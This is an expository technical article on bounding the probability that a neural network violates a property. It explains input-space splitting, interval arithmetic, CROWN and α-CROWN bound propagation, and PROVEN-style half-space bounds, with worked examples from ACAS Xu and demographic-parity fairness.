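# Bounding the probability that a neural network violates a property by splitting its input space

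## The probability being bounded and how to state the problem

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers in a way learned from data. Neural network verification means proving statements about such a function for every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Usually, the statement is that every input in the range gives an output that meets a requirement. Probabilistic verification instead concerns how likely the output is to break the requirement when inputs follow a known probability distribution.

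One family of methods computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network violates a property. These methods split the input space into regions and prove, for as many regions as they can, that the property holds everywhere in the region or fails everywhere in it. They then add up the probabilities of the regions they have decided.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves open

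A standard verifier takes a network, a condition on the inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the outputs. It returns either a proof that the output condition holds for every input that meets the precondition, or a counterexample, which is one such input for which it fails. A counterexample doesn't show how common violations are, and they could make up a millionth of the inputs or half of them.

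The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, built for unmanned aircraft, shows the difference. An early version stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (COC, or keep going), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values)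 determine which of the 45 networks is used.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and many later studies reuse the second. Property 2 applies to the 36 networks for which the previous advice was something other than COC. It requires that COC not have the highest score when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or faster. The highest score marks the worst option, so COC, the advice to keep going, must not rank last.

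Katz and colleagues' verifier found a counterexample for 35 of the 36 networks. They report that this later turned out to be acceptable behavior, since the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advice. The verdict "violated" therefore barely distinguishes these networks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) bounded the share of the input range that violates the property. After an hour of computing per network, the bounds were 0.08% and 0.29% for network N4,9, and 1.97% and 2.57% for N5,8. Both networks violate the property, but N5,8 does so on at least six times as large a share of its inputs.

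In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) give a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output should never be negative. The input (1, 0) produces -5, so a yes-or-no verifier can report a violation and stop. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, they count 8,951 violating points out of 10,201, or 87.7%. They point out that a developer can use this rate to rank unsafe models or track progress during training, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't allow.

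Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same problem for agents that learn by trial and error. A counterexample does not show whether the agent violates the property almost always or only in extremely rare cases. They also found that violating inputs can be concentrated in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. Testing on random inputs estimates the share of inputs that violate the property, but only with some stated confidence.

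### The violation probability

A network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. Each of these results belongs to one neuron. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A network built from ReLU layers computes a function made of flat pieces, which meet where individual neurons switch between these two cases.

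Training has finished before verification begins, so the weights and biases are fixed and all the randomness lies in the input. (Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are themselves random, pose a different problem with far more random quantities.) A property is a requirement that the network should meet. For each input x, a single number f(x) expresses it: f(x) is at least 0 when the property holds and below 0 when the network violates it. The input distribution describes how likely the various inputs are. With X standing for a random input from that distribution, the violation probability is

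p = P(f(X) < 0)

If all inputs in the range are equally likely, p is the share of the range that violates the property, which researchers also call the violation rate.

A very small network is enough to follow the methods by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one ReLU neuron:

f(x) = 0.4 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

Both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other, so the input space is the unit square and the probability of any part of it is its area. When x1 + x2 is at most 1, the neuron outputs 0 and f(x) is 0.4. As the sum rises above 1, f(x) falls steadily, and it is negative once the sum exceeds 1.4. The violating inputs therefore form a triangle in the upper right corner of the square, with corners at (0.4, 1), (1, 0.4) and (1, 1). Its two short sides have length 0.6, so p is exactly 0.6 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.18. For realistic networks, nobody knows the shape of the violating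 set in advance, and computing its size exactly is in general even harder than finding one counterexample.

Papers state the problem in slightly different ways. Some bound the probability that the property holds, which is 1 - p. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether the property holds with at least a required probability η, such as 0.95. It also requires f to be strictly above 0, so it counts an input with f(x) = 0 as a violation. This matters only if f is exactly 0 on a set of inputs with positive probability. That can happen in a ReLU network. For instance, changing 0.4 to 0 in the small example makes f(x) equal 0 on half of the square.

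### Safe, violating and undecided mass

Suppose a method has split the input space into non-overlapping regions, normally boxes with one interval for each input variable. The safe mass S is the total probability of the regions where the method has proved that f(x) is at least 0 throughout. The violating mass V is the total probability of those where it has proved that f(x) is below 0 throughout. The undecided mass U is the total probability of the remaining regions. The regions cover the whole input space, so S + V + U = 1.

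The bounds on p follow in one step. Safe regions contain no violations, and violating regions contain nothing else. This gives

p = V + (probability of a violation inside the undecided regions)

The last term cannot be less than 0 or more than U, and therefore

V ≤ p ≤ V + U

The regions proved violating give the lower bound, V, and the regions proved safe give the upper bound, 1 - S. Since V + U = 1 - S, the gap between the bounds is U.

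In the small example, f(x) never increases when either input grows, so checking one corner can prove a whole box safe or violating. The strip where x2 is at most 0.4 has its worst corner at (1, 0.4), where f(x) is exactly 0, so the whole strip is safe and S = 0.4. In the box where both inputs are at least 0.8, f(x) is -0.2 at the most favorable corner, (0.8, 0.8), so the whole box violates the property and V = 0.04. The remaining area of 0.56 splits into two boxes that each contain both safe and violating points. These two proofs alone show that p is between 0.04 and 0.60. This interval contains the true value, 0.18, but is still too wide to be of much use.

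Splitting the undecided part of the input space further can prove more of it safe or violating. Earlier proofs remain valid, so the lower bound V never decreases and the upper bound V + U never increases. A user can stop at any time and still have correct bounds. Someone who only needs to know whether the property holds with probability at least η can often stop early. The answer is yes once V + U ≤ 1 - η, and no once V > 1 - η.

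Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, and Boetius and colleagues both prove this inequality for their own algorithms, writing it in terms of the safe probability. The proof requires each region's verdict to be correct, which requires a sound bound on f, meaning one that is certain to hold for the given network. The regions must also not overlap, or the method would count some probability twice. Two regions may share an edge or a face, since these have probability zero when the inputs are continuous. With integer inputs an edge can have nonzero probability, so Boetius and colleagues round the two sides of a cut to different integers. Li and colleagues describe the probabilities of their regions as independent, but the proof does not need statistical independence.

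### Writing a property as one number

Many requirements are already close to the form f(x) ≥ 0. If the requirement is a linear inequality in the network's outputs y1, y2, ..., such as 2·y1 - y2 + 3 ≥ 0, then f(x) is the left-hand side. Wang and Tsiotras merge such an expression into the network's last linear layer, which gives a slightly different network with a single output.

When several conditions must all hold, f(x) is the smallest of their values, which is at least 0 exactly when all of them are. Bounding each condition separately and adding up the violation probabilities would count an input twice if it breaks two conditions, and the total could be well above p. When only one of several conditions needs to hold, f(x) is the largest of their values. For example, Li and colleagues test a network that steers a landing rocket. In certain tilted positions, the network must either angle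 the main engine or fire a side thruster in the correcting direction, so f(x) is the larger of the two corresponding numbers.

Neither operation takes the problem outside the class of ReLU networks, because

min(a, b) = a - ReLU(a - b)
max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b - a)

A verifier can therefore treat the property as a few more neurons at the end of the network.

ACAS Xu property 2 takes a maximum. Let y1 be the score for COC and y2 to y5 the other four scores. Then

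f(x) = max(y2, y3, y4, y5) - y1

This is negative exactly when COC's score is higher than all the others. Small slips in such formulas change the question. The version in Boetius and colleagues' appendix takes the maximum over all five scores, including y1, so read literally it can never be negative. Li and colleagues describe property 2 as forbidding COC from having the lowest score, which differs from the requirement Katz and colleagues defined. Li and colleagues also use Gaussian inputs, while Boetius and colleagues use uniform ones, so the percentages in the two papers are not comparable.

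The precondition needs the same care, because a violation rate can legitimately be measured over the precondition's box or over a wider range of inputs, and the results can differ greatly. For property 2, Boetius and colleagues spread the inputs uniformly over the box that the precondition describes, so their rate is a share of that box alone. In another of their properties, Katz and colleagues let the distance run from 0 to 60,760 feet, the aircraft's own speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200. The property 2 box covers about 0.02% of the space defined by those ranges, so a violation rate of 2% inside the box corresponds to about 0.0004% of the whole.

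### Fairness as a ratio of probabilities

Some requirements concern several probabilities at once. Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. It compares how often two groups receive a "yes":

P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ

A common choice for γ is 0.8, which means that the disadvantaged group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the other group's.

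No single input can violate this requirement, because it describes the population as a whole. Boetius and colleagues break it down into four ordinary probabilities:

- p1, the probability that a person is disadvantaged and gets a "yes"
- p2, the probability that a person is disadvantaged
- p3, the probability that a person is advantaged and gets a "yes"
- p4, the probability that a person is advantaged

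A conditional probability is a joint probability divided by the probability of the condition. The criterion therefore becomes

(p1 × p4) / (p2 × p3) ≥ γ

Each of p1, p2, p3 and p4 is the probability that some number is at least 0. For p1, for example, that number is the smaller of two terms. The first is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the second is at least 0 only for members of the disadvantaged group. The region-splitting method can bound each probability separately. The lower bounds on p1 and p4 and the upper bounds on p2 and p3 together give a lower bound on the ratio. Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives an upper bound on the ratio.

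Suppose, as an invented example, that each group makes up exactly half of the population, so that p2 and p4 cancel. If p1 is between 0.18 and 0.20 and p3 is between 0.21 and 0.24, the ratio is between 0.75 and about 0.95, so it may or may not reach 0.8. Further splitting might narrow p1 to between 0.19 and 0.195 and p3 to between 0.22 and 0.23. The ratio is then at least 0.82, so the network provably meets the criterion. Early in a run, the lower limit on p3 may still be 0. The ratio then has no upper limit, and the method cannot yet prove a network unfair.

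### Input distributions that give a region's probability cheaply

The result depends on the input distribution as well as the network. Boetius and colleagues examined several tiny networks that predict whether a person has a high income. The benchmark they used had input distributions that gave some probability to negative ages. One network met demographic parity at a threshold of 0.85 under one of these distributions, but failed when the researchers clipped that distribution to realistic values.

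The method has to compute the probability of every box it decides, and a run can produce a very large number of boxes. Boetius and colleagues therefore require distributions for which a formula gives this probability directly, so a user can't choose a distribution for its realism alone, as they ideally would.

Independent inputs are the simplest case. The probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals:

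P(box) = P(a1 ≤ X1 ≤ b1) × P(a2 ≤ X2 ≤ b2) × ...

For uniform inputs each factor is the length of the interval divided by the length of the full range. For a Gaussian (normal) input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the factor is

P(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ½ [erf((b - μ) / (σ√2)) - erf((a - μ) / (σ√2))]

where erf is the error function, which every numerical library provides. Intervals may extend to infinity, so an unbounded input is no obstacle to this part of the calculation. Li and colleagues instead start from a large finite box that holds more than 99.999% of the probability. Their limits remain correct, because they compute the upper limit on the safe probability as 1 minus the proved unsafe mass, and whatever lies outside the starting box automatically counts as undecided.

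For a discrete input, such as a person's number of working hours, the probability of an interval is just the sum of the probabilities of the values inside it. For a mixture, which draws each input from one of several simpler distributions chosen at random, the probability of a box is the weighted average of its probabilities under those distributions.

Inputs that depend on one another are harder, and for them a Bayesian network is often suitable. Despite the name, this is a probability model and has nothing to do with neural networks that have random weights. It arranges the variables in a graph and gives each one a distribution that depends only on the variables pointing to it. Suppose marital status depends only on whether a person belongs to the age group 17–34, 35–59 or 60–95. The probability that someone is married and between 30 and 40 is then

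P(age 30–34) × P(married | 17–34) + P(age 35–40) × P(married | 35–59)

Boetius and colleagues use these three age groups in a model they fitted to US census data. The grouping keeps the tables small, because marital status would otherwise need a separate distribution for each year of age.

Correlated Gaussian inputs do not fit this scheme directly, because the probability of a box under such a distribution has no closed formula. A change of variables gets around the difficulty. Let the inputs z have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Standard routines find a matrix A with Σ = A·Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. If x is a list of independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

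z = A·x + μ

has exactly the required distribution. Boetius and colleagues put this formula in front of the network as an extra linear layer and then split the space of x, where the product formula applies.

For two inputs with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, one suitable choice is z1 = x1 and z2 = 0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2. If the small example received these inputs in place of uniform ones, its function would become

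f = 0.4 - ReLU(1.8·x1 + 0.6·x2 - 1)

The new layer has merged with the weights that were already there, and the network is no larger than before.

A box in the new variables corresponds to a slanted parallelogram in the original ones. Likewise, a precondition that was a box in the original inputs, such as a minimum distance combined with a maximum speed, generally becomes slanted in the new variables and no longer matches the regions. Boetius and colleagues handle slanted preconditions with a ratio, as they do for fairness. They bound the probability that the property and the precondition both hold, bound the probability of the precondition, and divide the first by the second.

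## Bounding the network's output on one region

To decide a region, a method needs two numbers that enclose f(x) everywhere inside it:

lower bound ≤ f(x) ≤ upper bound, for every x in the region

The signs of these numbers determine the verdict:

- If the lower bound is at least 0, the whole region is safe.
- If the upper bound is below 0, the whole region violates the property.
- Otherwise, the region stays undecided.

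An undecided region may contain both safe and violating inputs, in which case only splitting helps. It may instead be entirely safe or entirely violating, with bounds too loose to prove it. A tighter bound can then decide the region without a split.

The tightest bounds are the exact minimum and maximum of f over the region. Finding these for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Bound propagation instead computes bounds that always contain the exact range of f but may be wider than it, and it needs only a few passes through the network.

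### Interval arithmetic

The simplest kind of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. In a linear layer, a neuron takes its smallest possible value when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Swapping these limits gives its largest possible value. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns a range from l to u into a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

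For the small example f(x) = 0.4 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) on the whole unit square, the calculation has three steps:

- x1 + x2 - 1 lies between -1 and 1
- ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) lies between 0 and 1
- f(x) lies between -0.6 and 0.4

The lower bound is negative and the upper bound is not, so the square stays undecided. The bounds are exact, because f(x) is -0.6 at (1, 1) and 0.4 at (0, 0). A better bounding method could not decide the square, so it has to be split.

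Interval arithmetic is rarely exact for larger networks, because it records the range of each neuron but not how the neurons vary together. Consider two neurons on the unit square:

h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = x1 + 0.5·x2

The range of h1 is 0 to 2 and the range of h2 is 0 to 1.5. If the next layer computes h1 - h2, interval arithmetic puts the result between 0 - 1.5 = -1.5 and 2 - 0 = 2. To reach -1.5, both inputs would have to be 0 (to make h1 equal 0) and 1 (to make h2 equal 1.5) at the same time. Subtracting the formulas instead of the ranges gives

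h1 - h2 = 0.5·x2

which lies between 0 and 0.5. The interval is seven times too wide, and this kind of error can build up from layer to layer.

The same loss occurs if a method bounds two outputs separately and then subtracts them. One reason to write the property as a single number f(x) is that a method that works with formulas can then cancel the terms the two outputs share.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

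Linear bound propagation allows such cancellations by carrying linear formulas in the inputs through the network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The formulas stay linear through linear layers, but ReLUs are nonlinear, so CROWN replaces each one with two straight lines, one above it and one below.

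Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u on the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU leaves z unchanged. If u is at most 0, the ReLU outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a single line describes it exactly. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable, and the lines are

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z - l) / (u - l)
ReLU(z) ≥ α·z, for any fixed α between 0 and 1

The upper line connects the endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU bends upward, so it never rises above this line between them. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. It never rises above the ReLU, because α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Every slope in this range gives a correct bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others.

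CROWN sets α = 1 if u is larger than the absolute value of l, and α = 0 otherwise, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required both lines to have the same slope. Zhang and colleagues used both methods to compute a distance that an input can move without changing the network's classification. The distances CROWN certified were up to 26% larger.

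CROWN also handles S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. Where z is positive, the curve bends downward, so the line between the endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. These positions are reversed where z is negative. If z can have either sign, a line from one endpoint that is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero can serve as a bound.

The upper line for an unstable ReLU is furthest from the truth at z = 0, where it is too high by

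-l·u / (u - l)

This error depends on both the width of the range and where zero falls within it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron whose input runs from -2 to 18 with one whose input runs from -4 to 4. The upper line is too high by 1 at z = 8 for the wide range, and by 2 at z = 0 for the narrow range. The neuron with the narrower range can therefore loosen the bound more.

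### Substituting back to the input

CROWN works backward from the output. To get a lower bound on f, it starts with f as a linear function of the last hidden layer and replaces each ReLU in that layer with one of its lines. The sign of the coefficient determines which line. A ReLU with a positive coefficient raises f, so its lower line gives a valid lower bound. A ReLU with a negative coefficient reduces f, so the calculation needs its upper line. The result is a linear function of the values entering that layer's ReLUs, and these are in turn linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the substitution eventually leaves a linear function of the network's inputs:

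f(x) ≥ a1·x1 + a2·x2 + ... + d

On a box, such a function always reaches its minimum at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. Each input takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if its coefficient is negative. The upper bound on f follows in the same way with the lines swapped.

For the small example on the whole square, l = -1 and u = 1, so the upper line for the ReLU is 0.5·(z + 1), which equals 0.5·(x1 + x2). The ReLU has a negative coefficient in f, so this line gives the lower bound:

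f(x) ≥ 0.4 - 0.5·x1 - 0.5·x2

The formula's minimum is -0.6, at the corner (1, 1). The lower line with α = 0 gives f(x) ≤ 0.4. These are the same as the interval bounds, so the square is still undecided. However, the formula also gives f(x) ≥ 0 wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 0.8, and some methods compute the probability of that part of the square directly.

The advantage over intervals appears once there are several neurons. Take the neurons from before, subtract 0.5 from each and apply a ReLU:

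z1 = x1 + x2 - 0.5
z2 = x1 + 0.5·x2 - 0.5
g(x) = ReLU(z1) - ReLU(z2)

On the unit square z1 runs from -0.5 to 1.5 and z2 from -0.5 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. For the lower bound on g, CROWN uses the lower line for the first ReLU, with slope 1, and the upper line for the second:

g(x) ≥ z1 - (2/3)·(z2 + 0.5) = (1/3)·x1 + (2/3)·x2 - 0.5

This is smallest at (0, 0), where it equals -0.5. The corresponding upper bound is

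g(x) ≤ 0.75·(z1 + 0.5) - z2 = 0.5 - 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2

which is largest at (0, 1), where it equals 0.75. Interval arithmetic gives only -1 to 1.5. The true range is 0 to 0.5, because z1 is never smaller than z2 and exceeds it by at most 0.5.

The corner where the lower bound reaches its minimum is also a good place to look for an actual violation. Li, Song and Li run the network itself on that input, which takes very little compute. If the network violates the property there, a yes-or-no verifier can stop. When the inputs are continuous, a single violating input adds nothing to the violation probability. It only shows that the region is not wholly safe, so there is no point in trying to prove it safe with a tighter bound.

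The lines for a hidden neuron depend on l and u, so a method must bound every hidden layer before it can bound the output. A variant called CROWN-IBP takes less computation because it gets these limits from interval arithmetic and uses backward substitution only for the output. Standard CROWN runs a separate backward substitution from each hidden layer, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, but the limits are usually tighter. Tighter limits bring the two lines closer together and can show that more neurons are stable. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to certify a result for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

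### Optimizing the slopes

CROWN sets each slope α based on one neuron alone, although the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output. α-CROWN instead searches for slopes that make the final bound as tight as possible.

In the example with two ReLUs, leaving the slope of the first one open gives

g(x) ≥ (α - 2/3)·x1 + (α - 1/3)·x2 - 0.5·α

The minimum over the square is -0.5 with α = 1, as before, and -1 with α = 0. The best choice is α = 2/3, which eliminates x1 from the formula and raises the minimum to -1/3. Changing the slope of the second ReLU doesn't improve the upper bound of 0.75.

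| Method | Lower bound on g | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | -1 | 1.5 |
| CROWN | -0.5 | 0.75 |
| α-CROWN | -1/3 | 0.75 |
| True range | 0 | 0.5 |

If g were the property, the whole square would be safe, but all three methods would leave it undecided. Even the best slopes cannot close the gap, because each ReLU is bounded by its own pair of lines, without taking into account that the two neurons rise and fall almost together.

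A real network has too many slopes to optimize by hand. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure. It starts from CROWN's slopes, computes the output bound, and works out how a small change in each slope would affect the bound. It then moves every slope slightly in the direction that tightens the bound, brings any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back into it, and repeats. The search may miss the best slopes, but any slopes in that range give a correct bound, so a program can stop after any step.

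The lower and upper bounds on the output usually need different slopes, so LeCates and Wu optimize them in separate runs. In each run, their program also adjusts the slopes of the backward substitutions that bound the hidden layers, which have their own. A change that improves the output bound may loosen the bounds on a hidden neuron and make other neurons unstable, so the program keeps the tightest bounds found so far for every hidden neuron.

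α-CROWN takes considerably more computation than CROWN because each of its steps repeats the full CROWN calculation. LeCates and Wu used 20 steps in their tests.

### Why smaller regions get tighter bounds

With interval arithmetic, a linear layer can multiply the width of the ranges by at most the largest sum of absolute weights for any neuron in the layer. A ReLU never widens a range. The width of the final bounds is therefore at most K times the longest edge of the box, where K depends only on the weights. As the box shrinks toward a point, the bounds converge to the value of f at that point.

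In the small example K is 2, so on a box whose edges are at most 0.05 long, the interval bounds are at most 0.1 apart. If f is 0.1 or more anywhere in such a box, the lower bound is at least 0 and the box is safe. If f is below -0.1 anywhere in it, the box is violating. Only boxes close to the line where f changes sign can stay undecided.

Boetius and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for CROWN on ReLU networks. They construct an interval method a little looser than ordinary interval arithmetic, show that its bounds always contain CROWN's, and apply the argument about widths to it. The guarantee gives little indication of how small the boxes must be in practice. Suppose each neuron in a layer has 50 inputs with weights of about 0.2 in absolute value. The layer can then multiply widths by 10, and six such layers can multiply them by a million.

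Linear bound propagation usually does much better than this worst case, because only unstable neurons introduce error. For an unstable neuron, the largest error of the upper line is at most a quarter of the width u - l, so it shrinks with the region and disappears once the region is small enough for the neuron to become stable.

If every neuron is proved stable, the network is a single linear function on the region. Backward substitution recovers this function exactly, and its minimum and maximum are at corners of the region. In the example with two ReLUs, neither z1 nor z2 can be negative when x1 is at least 0.5. On that half of the square, CROWN recovers g(x) = 0.5·x2, which lies between 0 and 0.5, so this half is safe. Interval arithmetic still gives -1 to 1.5 there, because it treats the neurons as independent even when both are stable. On the other half, where both neurons are still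 unstable, the best lower bound improves only from -1/3 to -1/4.

In the small example, linear bounds reach the same verdicts as the earlier corner checks, but without any insight into the shape of f. On the box where both inputs are at least 0.8, z runs from 0.6 to 1. The neuron is stable, so f(x) = 1.4 - x1 - x2, which lies between -0.6 and -0.2, and the box is violating. On the strip where x2 is at most 0.4, the neuron is unstable, with z between -1 and 0.4. The upper line gives

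f(x) ≥ 0.4 - (2/7)·(x1 + x2)

The minimum is exactly 0, at (1, 0.4), and the strip is safe.

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) measured how bounds tighten on actual networks by repeatedly shrinking a box around the point where the output was lowest and recomputing the lower bound each time. Recomputing the limits l and u for every neuron and drawing new lines improved the bound much more than keeping the old lines and changing only the limits on the inputs. The difference was larger for a deep ACAS Xu network than for a shallow one.

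A smaller region can get a worse bound than the larger one that contains it. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU whose input runs from -3 to 2. CROWN uses slope 0 and gets a lower bound of 0. If the range shrinks to -1 to 2, CROWN switches to slope 1, and the lower bound drops to -1. This cannot undo earlier verdicts, and a program can avoid it by keeping the larger region's bound whenever that is better. Optimizing the slope would also help in this example, since slope 0 is still allowed.

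### Cheap bounds or tight bounds

A method can bound many regions quickly or fewer regions more slowly. A bound that takes ten times as long to compute reduces the total time only if it cuts the number of regions by more than a factor of ten.

Bunel and colleagues compared yes-or-no verifiers on networks that included ACAS Xu. The verifier Planet spent about 1.5 milliseconds on each region. One of their own verifiers split regions and enclosed the ReLUs as Planet did, but recomputed all the neuron limits for every region. It took 1.69 seconds per region, about 1,100 times as long, yet performed significantly better overall because it needed far fewer regions. Their best verifier, which also chose its splits more carefully, settled 98.4% of the 188 ACAS Xu queries within an hour each, compared with 79.3% in two hours for Katz and colleagues' Reluplex.

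These verifiers used linear programming, a general optimization method, to compute their bounds. CROWN instead uses matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can do for many regions at once. It has therefore become a common compromise between intervals and methods that need more computation.

Boetius and colleagues tested intervals and CROWN within the same algorithm for bounding violation probabilities, using 18 fairness problems with a time limit of 15 minutes each. The algorithm solved all 18 with CROWN and 14 with intervals. CROWN was also faster on every problem, although the networks had only one or two hidden neurons. The algorithm can also use α-CROWN, but they ran their main experiments with plain CROWN.

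Computing very tight bounds on every region can waste computation when estimating a probability. If a network violates the property on part of its input space, some regions will always contain both safe and violating inputs, and no bound can decide them, however tight it is. These regions make up a growing share of the work as the others are decided. A yes-or-no verifier proving that a property holds doesn't have this problem, because all of its regions are safe and a tight enough bound would settle any of them. α-CROWN is most useful while regions are still large and many of them are undecided only because the bounds are loose.

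Recent work has also made the bounds faster to compute. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, implements interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN in C++. They compared its α-CROWN bounds with those of auto_LiRPA, a Python library that Boetius and colleagues use. auto_LiRPA also underlies the two top-placed verifiers in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The test covered 2,004 problems from 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets in the 2025 competition, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

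On CPUs, Luna finished 1,974 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five benchmark sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. The gains in tightness were mostly small. Luna's bounds were about 2% narrower on ACAS Xu, and the largest improvement was about 10%, on a set of networks that approximate controllers. The gains in speed were larger. Luna took an average of 1.41 seconds per ACAS Xu problem, compared with 6.19 for auto_LiRPA. On GPUs, both programs finished every problem, and Luna was roughly two to three times as fast.

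Much of this speedup may not carry over to region splitting. On ordinary processors, auto_LiRPA averaged at least 5.1 seconds on every benchmark set, even for very small networks, which suggests startup takes most of that time. A method that splits one input space into thousands of regions starts the program only once. Benchmark sets with longer running times give better evidence of faster calculation. On a set of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna took 13.3 seconds per problem on a graphics processor and auto_LiRPA took 25.4, with equally tight bounds.

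## Getting a probability from linear bounds without splitting

A worst-case verifier encloses f between two linear functions but uses only the minimum of the lower one and the maximum of the upper one. In the small example, these two values leave the whole unit square undecided, so p could be anything from 0 to 1. The linear functions contain more information than their extreme values, and *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed how to turn them directly into bounds on a probability. The method needs only one region, and researchers still used it as a baseline in 2025.

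### Two half-spaces around the violating set

Call the two linear functions low and high, so that for every input x in the region

low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ high(x)

If high(x) is below 0, then f(x) is too, so every input where high is negative violates the property. If f(x) is below 0, then low(x) is too, so low is negative at every violating input. The violating set therefore contains one of these simpler sets and lies inside the other, which gives

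P(high(X) < 0) ≤ p ≤ P(low(X) < 0)

Each of the simpler sets is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line when there are two inputs. The argument works for any input distribution, including those where the inputs depend on each other, as long as low and high enclose f everywhere X can fall.

In the small example, f(x) = 0.4 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), the upper line for the ReLU gives

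low(x) = 0.4 - 0.5·x1 - 0.5·x2

This is negative where x1 + x2 is above 0.8. The rest of the square is a triangle with area 0.8 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.32, so p is at most 0.68.

The lower line for the ReLU has an adjustable slope α, and gives

high(x) = 0.4 - α·(x1 + x2 - 1)

With slope 1, high is negative where x1 + x2 is above 1.4. That is exactly the violating triangle, so p is at least 0.18. With slope 0, high is 0.4 everywhere, so the bound is only p ≥ 0. Slope 1 puts p between 0.18 and 0.68 without splitting, and the lower bound happens to equal the true value.

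### The best slope for a probability

Slope 0 is nevertheless the better choice for a worst-case bound, as the following values show.

| Slope α | Upper bound on f(x) over the square | Lower bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.18 |

The upper bound on f(x) comes from the corner (0, 0), where a steeper slope makes high too large. This does not weaken the lower bound on p, because the corner is safe anyway and the bound depends only on where high crosses zero. CROWN's usual rule picks slope 0 here, so unmodified CROWN would give no useful lower bound on p.

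Optimizing slopes for the worst case can also ruin the upper bound on p. The earlier example with two ReLUs, g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 0.5) - ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2 - 0.5), has a violation probability of 0. The slope that α-CROWN chooses for it, 2/3, gives

g(x) ≥ (1/3)·x2 - 1/3

The right-hand side is negative everywhere except on the edge where x2 = 1, so the upper bound on the violation probability is 1. CROWN's original slope of 1 gives

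g(x) ≥ (1/3)·x1 + (2/3)·x2 - 0.5

This is negative on exactly half of the square, so the upper bound is 0.5.

Since any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a program can instead choose slopes that tighten the bound on the probability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do something similar in *PREMAP* (2024), as part of a method that also splits regions. They approximate a network's preimage, which is the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. They point out that robustness verification concerns the worst point in a region, whereas their approximation should match the preimage's volume as closely as possible. They therefore optimize the slopes for volume, which is equivalent to optimizing for probability when inputs are uniformly distributed.

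### Computing a half-space's probability

The remaining task is to find the probability that a linear function of random inputs is negative. Write the function as

low(x) = a1·x1 + a2·x2 + ... + an·xn + d

If the inputs are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then low(X) is a single Gaussian number. With a standing for the list of coefficients, its mean m and standard deviation s follow from

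m = low(μ)
s² = aᵀ·Σ·a

and the probability is

P(low(X) < 0) = ½ [1 - erf(m / (s√2))]

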